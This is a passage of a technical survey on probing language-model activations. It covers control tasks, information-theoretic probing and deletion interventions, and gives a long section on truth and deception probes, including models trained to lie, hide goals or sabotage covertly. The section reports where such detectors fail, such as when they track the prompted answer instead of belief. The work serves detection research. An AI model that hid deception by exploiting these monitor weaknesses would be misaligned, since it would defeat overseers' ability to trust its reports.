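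Selectivity also depends on how long the control probe trains. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) got 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones with an MLP on RoBERTa, another language model. The difference, a selectivity of 33 points, is far larger than for Hewitt and Liang's MLPs. But they used different data and stopped the control probe after as many updates as the real one had needed, which may have left it too little time to memorise the random tags. Such differences make selectivities from different papers hard to compare.

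### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues, who treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, reject the idea of holding a probe back. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the quantity they want:

$$I(Z; h) \ge \mathrm{H}(Z) - \mathrm{H}_q(Z \mid h)$$

$\mathrm{H}(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation. $\mathrm{H}_q(Z \mid h)$ is the probe's loss, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the right label. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter lower bound, while deliberately weakening the probe only loosens it. On this view, "the activation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task" are not competing explanations.

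Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. It gives every word a single tag, although real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

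In place of control tasks they propose control functions. A control function $c$ strips the activation down, for example to the identity of the word, and the gain measures what the stripping removed:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Z; h) - I(Z; c(h))$$

They estimated this for BERT, an early Google language model, against fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. The initial uncertainty about English tags was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and to 0.23 bits given BERT's activation, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the largest gain in any of the eleven languages was about 12%.

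The estimated gain on tags was slightly negative in six of those languages. The true gain can't be negative, because the activation also determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited data, which kept even the strongest probes they could train from extracting all the information in the activations. They also accept that a perfect probe would measure only a fact about the language, since BERT's activations contain the same information as the sentence. Their argument is valid for mutual information, but it mostly shows that mutual information is the wrong measure of what a target model has computed. They themselves call for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract a property.

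The two proposals are more similar than the debate over them suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show that selectivity and gain have very similar errors when both use the probe's loss instead of its accuracy. Their experiments are weaker evidence of this similarity than their theory. The rank correlations between the two criteria were between 0.09 and 0.16 in three languages, about as low as those between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion.

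### Random labels also test the activations

Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a problem with this assumption. They trained a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input, that made GPT-2 output the tag without a separate classifier. They compared this with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

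| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Control, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting had the worst selectivity of the three methods, which suggests it was the most able to learn a task by itself. But on the random copy it learned the least by itself, getting only 13.1% of the real tags right, compared with 47.9% for the MLP and 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag.

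The last column explains the conflict: all three methods did much worse on the random labels with the random weights, even though the labels were equally arbitrary for both copies. A probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the word's tag, so control accuracy also measures how easily the word can be identified from the activations. (Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which is probably why probes on it did well on the control.) The random copy isn't a clean test either. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest that noise in an untrained model may stop the prefix from learning at all, so prompting might still learn more from a trained model.

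Negative selectivity is therefore ambiguous. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports it for probes of two syntactic properties, and explains that word identity is very easy to read from the residual stream, while the true labels depend on context. The probes may still have found real syntax. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), by contrast, rightly used the check to reject its results for MLP probes of object colour. Across six language models, these probes had the right colour among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time, but there were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by learning the list. The control probes did as well or better in all six models, scoring 88.2% against 82.4% in one.

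### Charging the probe for its size

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both a probe's score and the effort needed to achieve it. In its setup, Alice has $n$ activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels and no probe, this takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. If they share a good probe, it takes far fewer, since a label that the probe predicts with high confidence takes almost no bits to send. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it to him.

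One way to pay is the variational code, which puts a price on the probe's weights $\theta$:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(z_i \mid h_i)$$

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution $\beta$. The KL term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$, which gives the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The remaining bits are those needed to send the labels.

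The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of $n_1$ labels without a probe, and both sides train the same probe on it. Alice uses that probe to send the next block, they retrain on everything so far, and so on up to the last block:

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(z_i \mid h_i)}$$

Here $S$ is the number of blocks, $B_j$ is the $j$-th block, and $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it. The code is longer when the probe needs more examples to learn. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels. Each takes 1 bit to encode before the probe is trained and 0.15 bits afterwards, when the probe gives every correct label a probability of 90%. If 10 examples are enough to train the probe, the total is about 24 bits. If it needs 50, the total is about 58 bits, although the finished probes are equally accurate.

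Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a two-layer MLP. Sending the tags without a probe would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

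On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a code nearly twice as long. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different sizes and depths on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten. The variational code also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. On the first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

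Measuring description length largely removes the need to tune the probe by hand, but researchers still have to choose which family of probes to train. That choice affects what counts as simple.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of family part of the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of functions that a reader may use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the set is

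$$\mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](z)\right]$$

and the usable information is the amount by which seeing $h$ reduces the reader's uncertainty, compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = \mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - \mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$$

An encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the plaintext does, but a reader who can't break the cipher can use none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, but it can't increase mutual information, because of the data-processing inequality.

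The same is true of the two-bit example. If all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally likely, an activation that stores the bits separately gives a linear reader 0 bits of information about whether they differ. Once a layer of the target model compares them and stores the result, a linear reader gets 1 bit. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the reader gets 1 bit in both cases, which is the mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues measure. So usable information can reflect a computation by the target model, provided that the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ are too limited to do the same computation.

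The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ amounts to a hypothesis about how the target model stores a property, and no proof can show which choice is right. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting a frontier, the best accuracy that probes reach at each level of complexity, so that the results don't depend on a single choice. Experiments that intervene on the target model face the same problem. Some learn a map between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations, then swap activations to test the match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the map is unrestricted. In its experiments, even networks with random weights matched almost perfectly.

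### What an activation adds to a baseline

A common precaution is to probe both the activation and a baseline, such as the plain word vector, and subtract the baseline's score from the activation's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can miss information that the baseline lacks. Suppose the word alone determines the tag for 90 words out of 100, and an activation holds the tags of only the other ten. A probe on the activation scores far worse than a probe on the word, so the activation appears to add nothing after the subtraction, even though it holds the ten tags that the word alone doesn't determine.

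Their fix is to give the probe both at once. With $B$ for the baseline, $[B; h]$ for the two vectors joined end to end, and $\text{Perf}$ for the probe's performance, the score is

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The second probe gets zeros in place of the activation. If performance is the negative of the probe's loss, the difference estimates conditional usable information:

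$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z \mid B) = \mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B) - \mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B, h)$$

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit ELMo's two layers. Simple subtraction had given the first layer 0.20 bits of information about coarse part-of-speech tags beyond the word vector, and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the word vectors faded, while the information from context persisted into much deeper layers.

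The baseline $B$ can be any information that a probe might exploit. If $B$ is the target model's answer, the score measures how much the activation adds to the answer alone. A score near zero means that this family of probes finds nothing relevant in the activation beyond the answer. A positive score could still come from the probe recovering the input text from the activation, so a careful test would include both the answer and a good encoding of the text in $B$.

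### What a control task rules out

A control task tests whether a probe could have got its score by recognising items and storing a label for each. If the same probe does much worse on random labels, memorising can't explain the difference, which is called selectivity. Barez and colleagues still present the method in their 2026 survey, and take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That inference is too strong, because the activations may instead encode something correlated with the property.

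A highly selective probe may still do some of the computation itself. An MLP with two hidden units can compute whether two bits differ, but it has almost no capacity to memorise random tags for thousands of words. It would therefore appear highly selective while doing the whole comparison itself.

A control task also doesn't rule out an answer shortcut. In the earlier loan example, a probe that read only the target model's decision scored 95%, and one that read the income scored 94%. Suppose the control task gives each application a random yes or no. Any probe gets about 50% of these labels right on new applications, so selectivity is about 45 points for the probe that reads the decision and 44 for the one that reads the income, which favours the wrong probe. The random labels are unrelated to the target model's decision, so reading the decision raises the real score without changing the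 control score. Using a linear probe doesn't help when the decision lies along a single direction in the activation. Measuring description length doesn't help either, since a probe that simple has a short code.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports a selective linear probe that reads the answer by design. The probe predicted the answer letter in five variants of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. At one of the two positions tested, its selectivity was above 25 points in all five variants. In one variant it was right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A probe trained on a concept that correlated with those letters could also read the answer.

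### Fitting the control to the shortcut

Assigning random labels to word types makes sense when the real label might depend on the word. Belinkov notes that the right control is less clear for properties of whole sentences. Giving each sentence a random label doesn't work the same way, because test sentences are usually new and a probe can't predict their labels, however much it memorised in training. The control score is therefore near chance by design. Such a control can detect test data leaking into training, but it is a poor measure of the probe's capacity.

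A better control preserves the suspected shortcut and removes any other link between activations and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies activations from a model's written-out reasoning into another run, and trains probes to predict which of these patches will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 80% of patches from a position succeed, 80% of its shuffled labels are still "success", but they are assigned to activations at random. A probe that predicts the real labels better than the shuffled ones must be using something besides position.

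*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines three controls. It shuffles the labels, compresses the activations to 64 numbers with a random matrix, and trains a classifier on short strings of characters from the input text. Only the text classifier tests whether surface wording is enough to predict the label.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) has some of the most careful recent controls, though it is mainly about why deleting a probe's direction fails to remove the information. Jiang trained small networks on tasks with a label at every position, such as how many brackets are open at each point in a string. This depth starts near zero and changes by one at each step, so it can be partly predicted from position alone. For the control, Jiang gave each string the full label sequence from another string. This preserves the typical depth at each position and how depth changes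 from step to step, but breaks the link between the labels and the string. Control probes scored between 24.2% and 24.3%, the score expected from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

Even so, a probe could compute the depth by subtracting closing brackets from opening ones, even if the activation encoded only the count of each. Jiang therefore also tested a harder property, which of two types the innermost open bracket is. At the test positions, a probe given only the current bracket or only the position did no better than chance, but one given the counts got 75%. Jiang then built test cases with matched counts and matched last four brackets, on which all of these baselines scored exactly 50%. On these cases, a linear probe on the third of four layers got 96% for transformers trained to predict the bracket type and 54% for transformers trained to predict the exact depth.

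These tests rule out position, counts and the most recent brackets as explanations for the probe's high accuracy on bracket type. They can't rule out that the probe was reading the networks' answer, because those networks had learned to output the bracket type.

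## Whether truth and deception probes track belief, answer or wording

The overlap between label and answer in Jiang's experiment also affects the probes that AI safety researchers rely on most. A truth probe predicts from an activation whether a statement is true, and researchers often treat its output as the target model's belief. A deception probe predicts whether the model is lying or trying to mislead someone. Either would help an auditor who otherwise has only a transcript of the lie.

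### Why one label covers three things

To train a truth probe, researchers collect simple true and false statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". They run the target model on each statement and label the activation by whether the statement is true. They can't observe the model's belief directly, so they pick facts that a competent model should know and use truth as a stand-in for belief.

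On such facts an honest model also answers correctly, and the true sentence is often the more familiar string of words. A probe can therefore match the labels by reading the model's belief, its answer or the wording. Suppose the model has to judge whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the wording probe has learned only that "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" go together in true statements. Ideal versions of the three probes would give these outputs:

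| What the target model does | Belief probe | Answer probe | Wording probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the statement is true and agrees | True | True | True |
| Knows it is true and denies it | True | False | True |
| Thinks the capital is Sydney and honestly denies it | False | False | True |
| Plays a character who thinks it is Sydney, and denies it | True, unless the role changes the belief | False | True |
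| Judges "Canberra is *not* the capital" and rightly rejects it | False | False | True |

Most training sets contain only cases like the top row. The other rows form a disagreement set, but each probe has only two possible outputs, so at least two of the three probes will agree on any single case. A good test therefore needs lies as well as honest mistakes or negations.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so only a probe that tracks belief could identify lies in general. Even a perfect belief probe would miss deception that uses true but misleading statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive in this way.

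### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

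$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalises uncertainty. The loss is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) and zero for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). It therefore can't determine whether a probability near 1 means "true" or "false", and Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever assignment was more accurate.

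CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with questions and false answers. This worked on one model, UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A probe that tracks belief would produce this result, but so might one that tracks wording.

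*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the question is consistent in this way, which contradicts the assumption that few features besides truth are. Take any function $h$ that assigns each question 0 or 1, for example by whether it has an even number of letters. Set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term becomes $[h - h]^2 = 0$, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The loss therefore can't distinguish knowledge from letter-counting. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute every such feature, or that training would find it. In practice, CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

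Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the trained probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. They could have been tracking either the prompt's wording or the model's answer, since the prompt also encourages the model to agree with Alice.

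Subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference within each pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

### What happens when a statement contains "not"

A probe trained on labelled statements can still fail to generalize if all the statements have the same form. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and a probe trained on labelled statements, and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "Canberra is not the capital of Australia".

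Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this failure in *Truth is Universal*. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $\pi$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. In simplified form, activations vary with truth as

$$h \approx \tau\, t_G + \tau\pi\, t_P$$

Here $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction that depends on whether the sentence would be true without the "not". On affirmative statements $\pi$ is always 1, so a probe trained only on them can't separate the two directions and learns their sum. If the directions are perpendicular, the probe's score on a negated statement is $\tau(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2)$. This score is close to zero when the directions have similar lengths, and has the wrong sign when $t_P$ is longer. With negated statements in the training data, their classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple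 statements and 95% on more complex lies.

Wording can't explain all the success of truth probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers given only the words. After training on number comparisons, the word classifier got 49% of Spanish-to-English translation statements right, while probes on two sizes of Llama 2 got 97%. But after training on "larger than" statements alone, the word classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because the pairs of numbers that make one kind true make the other false. The probe on the smaller Llama behaved almost exactly like the word classifier on these statements, getting 7% right, while the probe on the larger one got 55%.

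### Deception probes and the instruction to deceive

A deception probe needs examples of a model deceiving, which ordinary models rarely produce, so researchers usually tell a model to lie or give it a role that calls for lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this makes it doubtful whether responses labelled deceptive really are, because the model may be acting out a fiction or following a trained reflex, or the prompt may have changed what it believes.

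Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one of the best-known deception probes in 2025. They trained it on true statements, each paired once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, so the two classes differ only in the instruction. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe as a logistic regression on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. The training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the model could often still complete it either way, and no training example contains a finished lie.

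The probe still did well on new scenarios. Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from single tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold set from whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in the role-playing test set.

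Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to keep secrets, including one that assumes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the reply was false. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy on these models was 0.52 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. The probe also scored 0.5 when a prompt told a model without this training to keep the gender secret, so this kind of lie is enough to make the probe fail.

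Cooney and colleagues' own probe reads the activation where the model answers the question "Did you lie?". It scored 0.85 on the prompted secret but only 0.65 on the trained models. The probe may have failed to detect the belief, or training may have made the denial automatic.

### Lies and role-play as tests

The clearest comparison of these probes is in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They had models answer questions in character, for example as a flat-earther, and checked that the same models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. At first, each false answer followed a persona prompt and each true answer followed a neutral one, so the prompt alone revealed the label. They then placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

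Another test made the true answer break an instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)", which is correct but disobeys, or "[11]", which is false but obeys. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for telling true answers from false ones:

| Training examples | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
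| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions where the prompt demands the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four older probes rank obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths, so they partly track the answer that the prompt calls for. The probe in the top row does this because its training prompts ask the model to state a fact, so the true statement is always the obedient one. Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the bottom row to break that link, so its score of 0.976 under the persona prompts is better evidence than its perfect score on disobedience. Other confusions probably remain to be found, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed the disobedience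 test but scored 0.171 under the persona prompts.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reproduced the confusion in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards it for telling the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be reading either. With a rival they are always opposite, which gives

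$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

In a version of Gemma 2 that lied to rivals every time, the probe trained on allies had a truth AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer. It predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994, but someone who took it for a truth probe might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so they still contained the bit. Because the prompt states the bit, this probe may only be recovering the input, as Jayabahu acknowledges. In earlier layers, the probe trained on allies also predicted the truth perfectly, so whether it tracks the truth or the answer can depend on the layer.

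Other results are mixed. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and then froze it. The probe's output moved with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again. This is consistent with the probe tracking the model's answer, but the model's belief may also have changed.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found the opposite pattern in Llama trained to play historical figures. The model readily asserted outdated beliefs in character, but a truth probe's score for those beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. This is consistent with the probe tracking belief. But the outdated beliefs scored 0.43 after training, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, which is high for statements the model supposedly represents as false. Sturgeon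 and colleagues warn that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

### The same denial from two models

A stricter test keeps both the wording and the answer fixed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript. They then took two versions of one model that both deny having a certain hidden goal, although only one has it. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

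A probe that detected only the wording or only the denial couldn't do this. Belief is the natural explanation, but there are two others. Training a model to have a goal may leave traces besides a belief, such as greater familiarity with the topic, and the probes might detect those. The probes also read the activations after a follow-up question, "Did you respond truthfully?", so they might detect how likely the model is to confess. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured this likelihood directly by comparing the probabilities of the admitting and denying replies. Across eight models with hidden goals, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

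One of the eight steers paying business customers toward a particular cloud provider but acts normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no such goal. Von Klinski and colleagues would define a lie by the default assistant's beliefs, whatever character the model is playing. The probe may be right about free users if the character's beliefs determine what counts as a lie, but under von Klinski and colleagues' definition it may be missing nearly every lie told to them. The table's role-play row therefore has no agreed correct output.

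No single reading (belief, answer or wording) fits all the published results. Wording alone fits worst, because probes transfer to unrelated topics and can separate identically worded denials. Probes trained only on honest behaviour, or on instructions to be honest or dishonest, often act like probes for the answer the prompt calls for. Probes come closest to tracking belief when their training includes cases where the truth conflicts with the expected answer.

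Honest mistakes have had much less testing. Von Klinski and colleagues removed every question that the model got wrong by default, so their probe could be tracking the facts instead of what the model believes. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) comes closer to testing honest mistakes. Its detector uses a model's replies to unrelated questions, and it still gave a low probability of lying when researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones. But the model hadn't made those mistakes itself, and the detector could also flag a model that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so. It seems to detect a disposition to lie rather than a belief about a particular statement.

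### Monitoring without identifying belief

Many people who build these probes don't need them to track beliefs. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that a detector can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", from a weak hope, that it can help as one auditing tool among several. A probe could fulfil the weak hope by tracking general misbehaviour or anything else that tends to accompany lying. They consider the strong hope far out of reach and the weak one plausible.

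The best evidence for the weak hope comes from agents secretly carrying out a harmful side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with Kimi K3, a large language model that read the transcript. On the largest Qwen model they tested, with thresholds that flag 1% of harmless steps, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3 did. The probe also cost far less to run. Anthropic's alignment researchers argue that a reliable lie detector would make it harder for a model to hide something, even though a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

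This is a good case for running probes, provided someone checks what they flag. Suppose a model gives 100,000 replies, 100 of them lies, and the probe performs as the Goldowsky-Dill probe did after Cooney and colleagues' correction. It would catch about 73 of the lies but also flag 999 honest replies, so only about 7% of flagged replies would be lies. A probe that tracks obedience instead of honesty is most likely to fail when the prompt tells the model to lie.

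## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can accurately read a property from a target model that doesn't use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built training data in which a grammatical property, such as the tense of the verb, never varied, so it couldn't help a model with the task. Probes could still read the property from the trained models. Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. In a synthetic version of the experiment, probes read a property with accuracy well above chance even when its values were random noise.

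The table lists the main interventions that test whether a model uses a property. The example is a probe that reads the product 36 from a model working out 12 × 3 − 6.

| Intervention | If the output changes as expected | If the output stays the same | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the product | The model depends on something in the deleted part | The model doesn't need the product, or a usable copy remains | Delete as many random directions, and train a new probe on what remains |
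| Set the product to 40 | The model reads the edited part and treats it as the product | The model doesn't read that part, the edit was too small, or an intact copy outweighs it | Shift the activation equally far in random directions |
| Swap in the product from another input | The swapped part holds enough to change the answer | The swapped part lacks the product, or other parts still supply the old one | Swap between inputs with the same product, and repeat on a network with random weights |

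### Deleting a property

The simplest deletion removes a single direction. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The original probe now gives the same output for every input, but other directions may also encode the property. Iterative nullspace projection addresses this by training a new probe on what remains, deleting its direction, and repeating until no linear probe beats chance.

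In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used this erasure to remove a property from BERT's activations, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions far more than deleting the same number of random directions. Erasing phrase boundaries hardly hurt them, although probes could read those boundaries well. Across properties, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property.

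The comparison with random directions matters because deleting a large part of an activation will harm almost any network, whatever that part encodes. Deletion also sets a coordinate to zero, which is not the same as removing information about the property, because zero may be a value that the later layers have never received.

### Refitting the probe after a deletion

Many researchers still delete only the probe's own direction and take the change in accuracy as a measure of how much the model needs the property. Jiang tested whether that deletion removes the property by training a new probe on the edited activations. If the property is gone, the new probe should fail.

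Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five designs: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a running state as they read), and two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU). Each activation had 128 numbers. Each network was trained on one of three tasks. In the parity task, the network reports after each symbol whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. The second task was to track how a series of moves reorders three objects, which has six possible results, and the third was to track bracket depth. Jiang did four training runs for each combination of task and design, which produced 60 networks.

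After Jiang deleted one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 networks. For the transformer on bracket depth, both accuracies were 1.000. The information also remained after Jiang deleted all the directions the original probe used to tell the classes apart.

Neither a large drop in performance nor a small one shows whether the network needs the value, because deleting what the probe uses can leave another copy intact. Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no value twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. The network then fails if its later layers read the first copy, and works as before if they read the second.

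Jiang found both patterns. On bracket depth, deleting the probe's direction reduced the transformer's task accuracy by close to a third. On parity and the reordering task, the main text reports drops of 0.0% to 4.9%. But an appendix lists much larger drops for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The size of the single-direction effect is therefore uncertain, though the result with the new probe doesn't depend on it.

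Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 were gone. The table gives averages over the four training runs for some of the networks. A loss of 100% would mean the network's own accuracy fell to chance.

| Task | Network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (chance 0.50) | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
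| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Reordering (chance 0.17) | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| Bracket depth (chance 0.09) | Transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

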